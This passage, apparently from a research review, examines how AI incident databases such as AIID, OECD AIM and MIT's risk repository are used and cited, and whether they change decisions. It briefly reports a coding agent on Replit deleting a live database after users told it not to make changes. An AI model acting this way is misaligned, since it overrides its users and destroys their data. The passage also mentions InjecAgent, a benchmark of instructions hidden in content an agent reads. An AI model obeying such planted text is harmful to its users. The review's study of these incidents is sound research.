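A score of 98.2% means an editor would find the right incident in a list of three for all but about nine of the 475 reports. The comparison with BM25 is a little unfair, since only the vector models had trained on AIID's data. In a separate test, the researchers added training reports in the order they had arrived. Accuracy fell to 88.3% partway through before reaching 95.3% with all the reports, so more data did not always help.

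The test was also easier than an editor's real job. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. In practice, it would suggest three incidents even if none matched. The researchers had not tried the system in AIID's daily work but list this as a next step.

*LITMUS* (2026) is a tool that drafts "risk cards" for planned uses of AI. In experiments, it uses the MIT repository as its catalogue of risks, and it has a benchmark of 269 uses of language models. *RiskRAG* (2025) does a similar job for model documentation, drawing on existing model cards and AIID incidents. A risk missing from a tool's sources will probably be missing from its suggestions too.

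Developers of tools that test AI systems often start from sources other than public risk databases. Galdon Clavell and colleagues developed the Eticas taxonomy from their auditing experience and linked its entries to 18 other frameworks, including MIT's. An auditor can therefore report a result under MIT's privacy heading even though the test did not come from MIT. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, takes its 335 risk categories from laws and policies. Its software monitors new regulations and has added 21 categories based on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions. Legal clauses are probably easier to turn into tests than broad categories such as "competitive dynamics", because they often state what a system must not do.

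Incident records can still show what a benchmark fails to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in information that an AI agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in these ways. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after users had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

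### What a citation can mean

A researcher who cites a database may have used it in any of these ways, or barely at all. A citation can mean:

- Background: the paper mentions the database, perhaps as evidence that AI causes harm.
- Critique: the paper examines how well the database works.
- Data source: the researchers analyse its records.
- Coding scheme: the researchers sort their own material into its categories.

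A total citation count adds all of these together. No published review appears to count them separately. *Learning about AI ethics from cases* comes closest, but it surveys incident databases and about 2,000 of their cases, including 100 on education, not the papers that cite the databases. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page lists publications that cite the database as a whole, but not those that cite only individual incidents. The list is grouped by year and publication type, and ends in 2023. Some of the publications are on subjects as distant as literary translation and music research, and probably cite the database only as background.

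A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers citing AIID from June 2025 onwards returned ten results, a small sample that gives a rough idea of the mix of research. Three of the papers have not been mentioned earlier in this report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines AI companies' policies for outsiders who report flaws. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) discusses sources of information about attacks on AI, and *RiskNet* (2026) is a dataset of AI incidents from the news.

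| Paper | Type of citation | How it uses AIID |
|---|---|---|
| *Automating AI Failure Tracking* | Data source | Trains and tests software on its reports |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Data source | Classifies responses, with 1,200 entries from AIID |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Data source | Group past failures to score risks |
| *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* | Data source and coding scheme | Sorts 1,130 incidents by MIT's taxonomy, as hosted by AIID |
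| Kumar and colleagues | Data source and critique | Search it for agent incidents and compare its fields with their own |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Data source and critique | Count matching incidents and explain the pitfalls |
| Ezell and colleagues | Critique | Identify missing information about causes |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Critique | Compare its definitions and taxonomies with others |
| *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* | Background | Describes it as a possible source of evidence |
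| *RiskNet* | Unclear | Cites several papers about AIID |

Six of the ten papers use AIID's records as data. The share among all papers that cite AIID is probably much lower, because the search favoured papers about incident data and would have missed most passing mentions.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* sorts both incidents and the types of flaw named in company policies into MIT's categories to compare the two. Researchers often have to do this kind of sorting themselves because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, AIID has not applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database.

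Researchers who use AIID as data also need to give the date they downloaded it, so that others can repeat the study. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, but Rao and colleagues found 869 in the database in January 2025. AIID has since added incidents from earlier years, which could explain much of the difference.

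## How widely are the databases used?

Most usage figures for the databases come from the organisations that run them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes running totals on its website. AIID's figures come from McGregor's appeal for sponsors in January 2026.

The OECD appears to publish no visitor numbers for AIM. *About our work, partnerships and governance*, which describes the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI, names policymakers and AI practitioners as AIM's intended users. The abstract of a conference talk (OECD, 2026) describes AIM as "widely utilized by the international policy and research community", but neither source gives figures. The closest match to MIT's citation count is a pair of lists on OECD.AI, *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions* and *OECD.AI in academic journals and papers*.

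| Figure | Source | Date or period | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 370,000 website users and 800,000 views | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2026; period not given | Reach |
| Over 5,000 newsletter followers | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2026 | Reach |
| Over 360 citations | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2026; period not given | Reference |
| Over 4,500 links from more than 1,600 websites | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2026 | Reference |
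| Over 400,000 active users of AIID | McGregor | 2025 | Reach |
| AIID traffic equal to nearly 80,000 full downloads | McGregor | November 2025 | Reach |
| 15 official documents and speeches, none citing AIM | *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions* | 2020 to 2026 | Reference |
| 16 academic works, two citing AIM | *OECD.AI in academic journals and papers* | 2024 to 2025 | Reference |

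None of these figures reaches the levels of incorporation or decision.

### Visitors

The MIT and AIID totals are hard to compare. MIT's total covers its whole website, including the incident tracker and the Governance Map, so fewer people looked at the risk repository itself. MIT also gives no start date for its count. If the count began when the repository launched in August 2024, it covers at least 18 months, because MIT's page mentions the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out in February. MIT's average would then be below 250,000 users a year, compared with AIID's 400,000.

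A "user" in web statistics is usually a browser or device, so someone who visits from a phone and a laptop may count twice. MIT's figures average about two page views per user, which suggests that many people look something up and leave, although a small group could be returning often.

Page views are also a poor guide to serious use. A risk manager who copies MIT's spreadsheet and spends a month turning it into a risk register may add only two or three views. MIT offers the spreadsheet through Google Sheets and OneDrive, and the number of people who copy it would be a better sign of use, but MIT does not publish that number.

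Neither site seems to rely on advertising for its visitors. McGregor says that AIID does not advertise and that its traffic is "100 percent organic", while MIT describes its site as one of the top results for searches on AI risks and incidents. People are evidently looking for this information, but the totals do not distinguish students writing essays from regulators drafting rules.

### Software agents

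AIID's November figure needs particular care because it measures the data AIID sent out, not the number of downloads. The traffic equals almost two copies of the complete database a minute. If 400,000 users a year were spread evenly, there would be about 33,000 a month, and the November traffic would equal more than two full copies for each. The actual number of users that month could be higher, since November may have been busier than average and returning users count in more than one month. Even so, visitors reading a few records each are unlikely to account for all the traffic.

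McGregor suspected that some of the traffic came from software, and attributed the following month's rise in hosting costs to "users (and agents?)". He gave no breakdown. Software may have affected the number of active users less than the data total, because web statistics often exclude programs that identify themselves as bots.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes a file to guide language models and AI agents around its datasets, with instructions to check the linked pages before giving exact counts and to prefer MIT's own pages to copies elsewhere. Some automated visits are made on a person's behalf. If a compliance officer asks an AI assistant which risks apply to a hiring tool, the assistant may read MIT's page and the officer may never open it. A program that copies the whole site every week could generate far more traffic without anyone reading the result. Visitor counts can therefore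 overstate or understate how many people use the information.

### Citations and links

The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists its citations under the heading "Influence", along with more than 50 presentations and engagements and more than 500 expressions of interest in collaboration. The presentations, which include talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, show what the team did and who invited it. The expressions of interest may not have led to any joint work. As the earlier sample of papers on AIID showed, a citation can be anything from a passing mention to a full analysis of the data.

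MIT gives a total of 360 citations but no list, so outsiders cannot sort them by type or by which MIT resource they cite. The OECD's lists show that such a total can greatly overstate a database's use. Only two of their 31 entries cite AIM: a book chapter on international AI governance and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The official documents mostly cite the OECD's definition of an AI system, its AI principles or its economic data. Several are about OECD joint projects, such as a report commissioned by the Korean government.

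Both lists also omit some works that use AIM, including the International AI Safety Report, which charts AIM's data, and Ledford's study of harm to workers. AIM therefore has more than two citations, but the OECD has not published a count.

MIT's 4,500 inbound links average fewer than three per linking website. Some may be in university reading lists or company guidance, and others in news stories about the launch. Search engines tend to rank a site higher when many others link to it, which can bring it more visitors, so the link and visitor numbers partly measure the same thing.

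McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that AIID's work has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems, but he does not explain how he got that number. As one example, he says the Guardian relied on AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". This claim is easier to check, and the report probably reached many people who have never heard of AIID.

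He is much less positive about whether organisations contribute data, and AIID seems to have far more readers than contributors. AIID was meant to be part of a network in which companies and governments would collect and share their own incidents, but after eight years, he writes, that network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He mainly blames companies' fear of liability. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but they don't share them.

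### Endorsements

Unlike visitor counts, the six endorsements on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site identify people and their employers. MIT presents them as a selection from the researchers, policymakers and practitioners who rely on its work, but none of the six works for a government. Two describe a specific task. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI used the repository to develop his company's list of risks, as the company's publications confirm. Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says it lets her team map real incidents to MIT's categories and track patterns.

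The other four mostly praise the repository's quality or recommend it to others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the best known of them, calls it "a valuable database". Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which MIT lists among its citations, so his endorsement and that citation should not count as independent signs of influence. The Partnership on AI also has a connection, since it helped McGregor start AIID. The endorsements can be sincere despite these ties, but MIT would have had no reason to publish a comment from someone who tried the repository and gave up, and six satisfied users cannot show what share of all users are satisfied.

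### What professionals say they do

The best evidence that does not depend on web traffic comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who consulted 42 professionals working on AI risk and safety between January and April 2026, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom they had already consulted, for a total of 57 people. Five of those consulted and four of those surveyed worked in government.

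Mengesha and colleagues asked people in different sectors how they currently keep track of AI risks and incidents. Interviewees described relying on news alerts, personal networks and ad hoc searches. They do not report how many interviewees also used AIID, AIM or MIT's repository. An ad hoc search may well lead to one of these sites, since they are prominent in search results. But the interviewees' work involves AI risk, and they would probably have listed a database among their main methods if they consulted it routinely, so occasional use seems more likely.

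Lack of interest does not explain this. In the survey, 34 of the 44 respondents, including all 11 in policy and civil society, gave the highest possible score when asked how much they needed to keep up with AI risk and harm to do their jobs.

The survey's table and text are inconsistent about how hard it is to know which risks are becoming more frequent or severe. In the table, 23 respondents rated this 4 or 5, where 5 is labelled "very easy", but the text describes it as one of the tasks that respondents found hardest. The table's labels are probably reversed, in which case about half of the respondents found the task hard and 13 found it easy.

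### Would they use better data?

Mengesha and colleagues also described their own method, which separates changes in harm from changes in use, and asked whether people would use it. They told respondents that using it to answer one question takes one to two hours.

| Answer | Respondents out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Would have time to apply the method | 35 (79.5%) |
| Would feel confident applying it | 37 (84.1%) |
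| Would use results on a dashboard, if they could trust them | 42 (95.5%) |

The paper's main text rounds the first figure to 80% and presents it as the share who would apply the method directly. But having the time to do something is a weaker commitment than planning to do it, and people often overestimate both. The 95.5% is also conditional on trust, and saying yes to a free dashboard commits a respondent to nothing. There is no data yet on actual use after a few months.

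The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because people who agree to discuss AI incident monitoring are likely to care about it already. The researchers also have a stake in the answers. Two of the seven work at MIT FutureTech, which hosts the AI Risk Initiative, and McGregor runs AIID. Respondents may have wanted to encourage a project whose designers had just explained it to them.

The interviews are more informative about what people would do with reliable trends. The table shows the answers from five sectors, which included 31 of the 42 people consulted.

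| Sector | People consulted | What they would use incident trends for |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting and advice | 10 | Justifying spending on governance; standardising how they classify incidents |
| Financial services | 7 | Making the case for security reviews; informing insurance underwriting |
| Civil society | 7 | Planning, setting priorities and persuading decision-makers |
| Government | 5 | Risk assessments; communication between departments; scoping new research |
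| Health care | 2 | Submissions to regulators that must consider how large a harm could be |

Several of these uses involve persuading someone else, such as a board or a minister. Even a minimum count can help with that, as the government interviewees said, but an insurer setting a price would need a rate.

The method was of little use to two groups. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities, or study how attackers might use the models, base their decisions on what new models can do and when companies will release them. The second group works under frameworks and controls that already determine most of what they do, so tracking incidents was secondary. Civil society groups were keen but short of staff, and may depend on others for the analysis.

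### What users asked for

Apart from better estimates of trends, the most common request was for more incident data that users could filter and sort. Consultants also wanted links to established standards, such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, so that they would know which controls to review when a trend was rising.

The existing databases only partly meet the first request. Anyone can download AIID in full, but AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to run repeated searches over different dates and combine the results. That is tolerable for a research project but would discourage a compliance team that wanted monthly updates. More data could also make the duplicates in AIM a bigger nuisance, unless the filters improved too.

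Respondents set four conditions for trusting results on a dashboard:

- A transparent method that others can reproduce
- Clear rules on which incidents to include
- Open acknowledgement of reporting bias and missing data
- Consistency over time

AIID's published editorial rules partly meet the first two. AIM also publishes its method, but it changed that method in November 2024, which makes the fourth harder to meet. Consistency can also conflict with the request for more data, because each new source raises the incident count even if incidents have not become more frequent. An operator could deal with this by publishing one series from a fixed set of sources and another from everything it collects.

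### MIT's study of users

Peter Vartarian, a research fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, leads a study at MIT FutureTech that may provide a more direct answer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls it the "first ecosystem-wide study" of how people interact with AI incident data and databases. The study appears to have no published results. The Initiative's team page links to none, and its index of research reports does not list the study.

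Survey results will depend heavily on who takes part. A questionnaire on AIID's or MIT's website would reach people who already visit, but miss those who rely on news alerts or see the data in another company's software. Asking a bank's risk staff to describe the last AI incident they looked into, and where they found out about it, would give better evidence than asking whether they find incident databases useful.

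## Is there evidence that they change decisions?

A database changes a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the database, so proving this requires either a comparison group that decides without it or a documented trail linking the database to the decision.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example had planned to let its chatbot write its own answers about fees, then read the Air Canada record and switched to using the price list. Meeting minutes from that week recording the Air Canada case as the reason would be good evidence that the database changed the decision. A mention of the case in the finished register would be much weaker evidence, because staff could have added it after making the change for other reasons.

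Interviews could uncover such cases, but only if researchers ask about them. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, did not ask the professionals they consulted which decisions an incident had changed.

The clearest evidence so far comes from Credo AI's software. The company cites only the MIT repository for some of the scenarios in its risk library, so the library would probably be different without the repository. There is no similar record of a Credo AI customer changing an AI system because of one of those scenarios.

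### Experiments with individuals

In several studies, researchers showed people accounts of AI harm and recorded their responses. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) tested AIID in a university class. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that shows AIID incidents to people building AI applications, and *RiskRAG* tested reports drafted from model documentation and AIID incidents.

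Two later studies cover related topics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used invented stories of harm. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matched incidents from AIAAIC to new products.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues | 30 students | The same students before the class | Awareness and priorities |
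| Wang and colleagues | 42 Google staff | A written guide to imagining harms | Length and quality of a list of harms |
| *RiskRAG*, final study | 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Risk sections of ordinary model cards | Quality of reasoning; choice between two models |
| Nahar and colleagues | 29 practitioners | Plainer invented stories | Time spent and range of harms listed |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 people familiar with AI | Participants' earlier approach | How they reasoned about risks |

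None of the five lists a change to a real AI system among its main findings.

In the classroom study, each student looked through ten AIID incidents and examined one closely. Teams of four then found an incident that AIID had missed and submitted it. Two-thirds of the students said the exercise made them more motivated to take the course. Students' answers about which value was most urgent shifted from fairness, privacy and transparency towards safety and accountability.

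Feffer and colleagues suspect that the students' priorities shifted because AIID contains many accidents and few cases in which anyone faced serious consequences. If so, the shift reflected what AIID happens to collect. The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

### Farsight: longer lists of harms

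Farsight works inside the software where people write instructions for a language model. It shows news articles about AIID incidents that resemble the user's project. It also uses a language model to list the project's possible uses, the people they could affect and the harms that could follow.

Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Next, they examined a different application using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a guide that combined Microsoft's advice with a published list of harms. Each group had 14 randomly assigned participants. Finally, all participants listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

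People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had at the start. Users of the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and users of the guide listed 0.1 fewer. Seven raters then scored how likely and severe each harm was, without knowing which tool the participant had used. These scores did not change significantly for any group, so there is no clear evidence that participants learned to list harms that were more important. But the raters' agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect, so they could easily have missed a real improvement.

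The experiment also can't show how much the incidents contributed, because both versions of Farsight combined them with the language model's suggestions. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features, and some said the articles were irrelevant to their project or took too long to read. The suggestions may therefore account for most of Farsight's effect.

One participant in the Farsight study said they would rethink whether their application was worth building. This was the closest thing to a design decision in the study. Other participants felt anxious because Farsight listed dangers without explaining how to reduce them.

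### RiskRAG: a choice between two models

The final RiskRAG study came closer to measuring a decision. Participants chose between two AI models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to transcribe speech. They then read a risk report and an account of a related AIID incident, such as an image system labelling a Black couple as gorillas, and could change their choice. Each participant did the exercise twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections from the models' own documentation.

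Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading the RiskRAG report. Media professionals also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The effect on the choices themselves was small. About 31 of 38 developers (82%) changed their minds with RiskRAG, compared with about 29 (76%) with the ordinary documentation. Among designers, the shares were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people out of 40. Media professionals did not change their minds more often with RiskRAG.

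These figures cannot show what AIID contributed, because participants read an incident in both conditions. The incidents may have caused the high rate of switching in both, but the invitation to reconsider may have been enough. Switching was also not necessarily an improvement, since the researchers deliberately chose models of similar quality. A more informative experiment would include a model with a weakness similar to a past failure, then test whether people who read about that failure avoid the model more often than people who did not.

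The classroom, Farsight and RiskRAG studies report early results. Farsight and RiskRAG used language models that are now several generations old, and newer models may find more relevant incidents.

### Later trials

RiskLens, from November 2026, tries to improve how incidents are matched to products. It compares them on eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the intended users, and on how similar their descriptions are. In paired comparisons with a generic method, a language model preferred RiskLens's matches 86.2% of the time. These comparisons, with some human checks, measured how relevant the matches looked to the model, but not whether they help a product team.

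With RiskLens, the 21 participants considered a wider range of risks and used incidents more often to justify their judgements. Their feedback led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The additions make sense because a past failure may have little relevance to a product that already has a safeguard against it.

Better matching will not help if people ignore the results. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Data scientists there mostly treated risk templates as extra paperwork, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. A completed risk register is therefore poor evidence that anyone used it to make decisions.

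Nahar and colleagues then tested "sticky stories", which a language model writes to be surprising, severe and relevant to the reader's own system. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. People who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

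The experiment suggests that the choice of incident matters, although it did not test real incidents. Many practitioners had grown used to headlines about biased hiring tools and self-driving crashes, which seemed to have little to do with their work. A little-known incident involving a product like theirs might hold their attention better. Unlike invented stories, real incidents also show that the harm can happen.

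### Incidents and the path to regulation

Researchers can't randomly choose which parliaments get a database, so evidence that databases influence laws has to come mainly from documents. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) argues that incidents have long driven the regulation of complex technologies, because they expose dangers that designers did not foresee or companies kept secret.

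An analysis of seven aviation incidents that killed 1,460 people led to international language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to its safety regulator, which separated safety from the goal of producing oil.

Lupo expects AI to follow a similar path. He compares three incident databases, including AIID and AIAAIC, with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Only some of the proposal's high-risk categories fit the incident data.

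| Area | Incident data | The 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Second most affected sector in AIAAIC | Several uses are high-risk |
| Courts and justice | Only 11 incidents in AIAAIC | Several uses are high-risk |
| Self-driving vehicles | Among the most common technologies in AIID's incidents | Not on the high-risk list |

The mismatches make it unlikely that the Commission based its list on incident counts. There are good reasons for them, though. The EU has separate safety rules for vehicles, and a faulty AI system in a court could do serious harm even if few incidents are on record.

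Lupo writes that he cannot assess in his paper how far incidents in government influenced the Commission, but he thinks it plausible that highly publicised cases did. His example is COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics accused it of bias against ethnic minorities, and the Commission's proposal later classed such systems as high-risk.

If COMPAS influenced the Commission, it much more likely did so through press and academic coverage than through a database. The controversy began in 2016, while the paper introducing AIID appeared in 2020, a year before the proposal.

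The same doubt applies to most well-known incidents. Richards and colleagues explain that incident databases rely mainly on media reports, and *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) says that AIAAIC requires coverage by trusted mainstream outlets. A lawmaker may therefore have learned of an incident from the same article as the database's editor. A database is more likely to influence a decision when it reveals a pattern across many minor stories, or keeps a case available after the press has stopped covering it.

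### What a convincing trail would look like

Lupo compared the databases with published texts, a method that cannot reveal why officials added a provision. The reasons are more likely to be in consultation responses, impact assessments and committee records. A strong case would have four parts:

1. An early draft lacks the provision.
2. A submission or briefing presents evidence from a database, such as a group of similar incidents.
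3. A later draft adds the provision.
4. Officials give that evidence as a reason for adding it.

The order matters because officials may look for supporting evidence after settling on a policy. If the provision was already in the first draft and the citation appears only in the last, the database probably did not prompt the provision. The evidence in the second step should also include something the press had not already reported, such as a count or a comparison between sectors.

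Legislative records may contain a case of a database changing a decision, but academic claims of influence are not enough to establish one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* describes AIID as "integrated into regulatory and educational practices" and cites two works in support. Its descriptions of the two works match Lupo's article and the classroom study. If those are the sources, the evidence consists of an article that could not assess the influence of incidents on the Commission and a trial in one course.

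Rodrigues and colleagues call incident databases a powerful tool for prudent decision-making. Their review of four databases and interviews with people who ran them are good evidence of what the databases are for, but not of what users do with them.

### Do shared definitions count as influence?

A database can also affect policy through its vocabulary, even if officials never consult its records. The OECD's reporting form is the best-documented example. AIID was one of four sources for the form's fields, so some fields may have been kept or dropped because of AIID's categories.

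This arguably counts as influence because definitions have practical consequences. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor and report, and what the law requires of them. An earlier version of New York's AI safety law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version changed companies' duties by adopting California's definition, under which a single injury can be enough if a developer loses control of its model.

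The definitions in California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act do not seem to come from the databases. New York took its wording from California's law. None of the three laws defines the general term "incident", which AIID and the OECD worked on. Each defines a narrower category, such as the EU's "serious incident", which leaves out the near misses that AIID includes. The OECD also aligned its own definition of a serious incident with the draft AI Act.

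Shared definitions are a form of influence. They are evidence that officials found the categories useful, but not that the incident records changed anyone's mind. Sidhu and colleagues still list as an open problem how to test whether new definitions have their intended effect.

### A feasible test

A randomised trial with companies' risk teams could measure the effect of the records directly. Each team would be preparing a risk register for a real AI project, and researchers would assign it at random to one of three groups:

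- Matched incidents: the team gets ten AIID records about similar systems.
- Random incidents: the team gets ten AIID records chosen by chance.
- Web search: the team gets the same amount of time to look for past failures online.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether matching helps, and comparing the first with the third would show whether the database adds anything to what a team could find in the press.

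A software vendor such as Trustible could make this practical by giving its incident-matching feature to randomly chosen customers first and to the others six months later. Outside researchers should run the trial, since the vendor would benefit from a good result. They should include every eligible team, not just volunteers, because Nahar and colleagues suspect that earlier tools worked best for people who already cared about AI risks.

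*The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI stories make policy risks feel closer, is a useful model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and compared the stories with an expert's account and with a placebo, in which people used the same software to imagine something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The placebo helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of using a new tool.

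They aimed for 300 people in each group. A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same number:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 296 people per group for a small effect (*d* = 0.23) and 63 for a medium one (*d* = 0.5). With 14 people per group, the Farsight study could reliably detect a difference between two tools only if *d* was at least about 1, a very large effect.

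The trial of risk teams would need about 190 teams across the three groups to detect a medium effect, with each team counted as one participant. Teams in the same company may share what they learn, so the researchers should put all of a company's teams in the same group where possible, which would require more teams.

Specialists would score the registers without knowing which group each team was in. Someone would first have to remove the names of incidents, since a mention of Air Canada could reveal a team's group. Before the trial, other specialists would list the most important risks of each project. The scorers would count how many of those risks each register covers and how many of its entries are irrelevant, and judge whether the controls fit the risks. This would avoid rewarding a team just for writing a longer list.

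The scorers should also practise together. Three raters in the RiskRAG study did so before scoring participants' explanations, and their agreement reached 0.82 on the number of risks and 0.78 on overall quality. Farsight's raters had a harder task, because judging how likely a harm is takes more guesswork than counting the risks in a text.

Six months later, the researchers should check the projects' records for new controls, narrower permissions, delayed launches and cancellations, because a better register would not prove that the database had changed a decision. They would count a change only if it addressed one of the important risks on the specialists' list. If 15% of teams normally made such a change and matched incidents raised the share to 30%, the trial would need about 120 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
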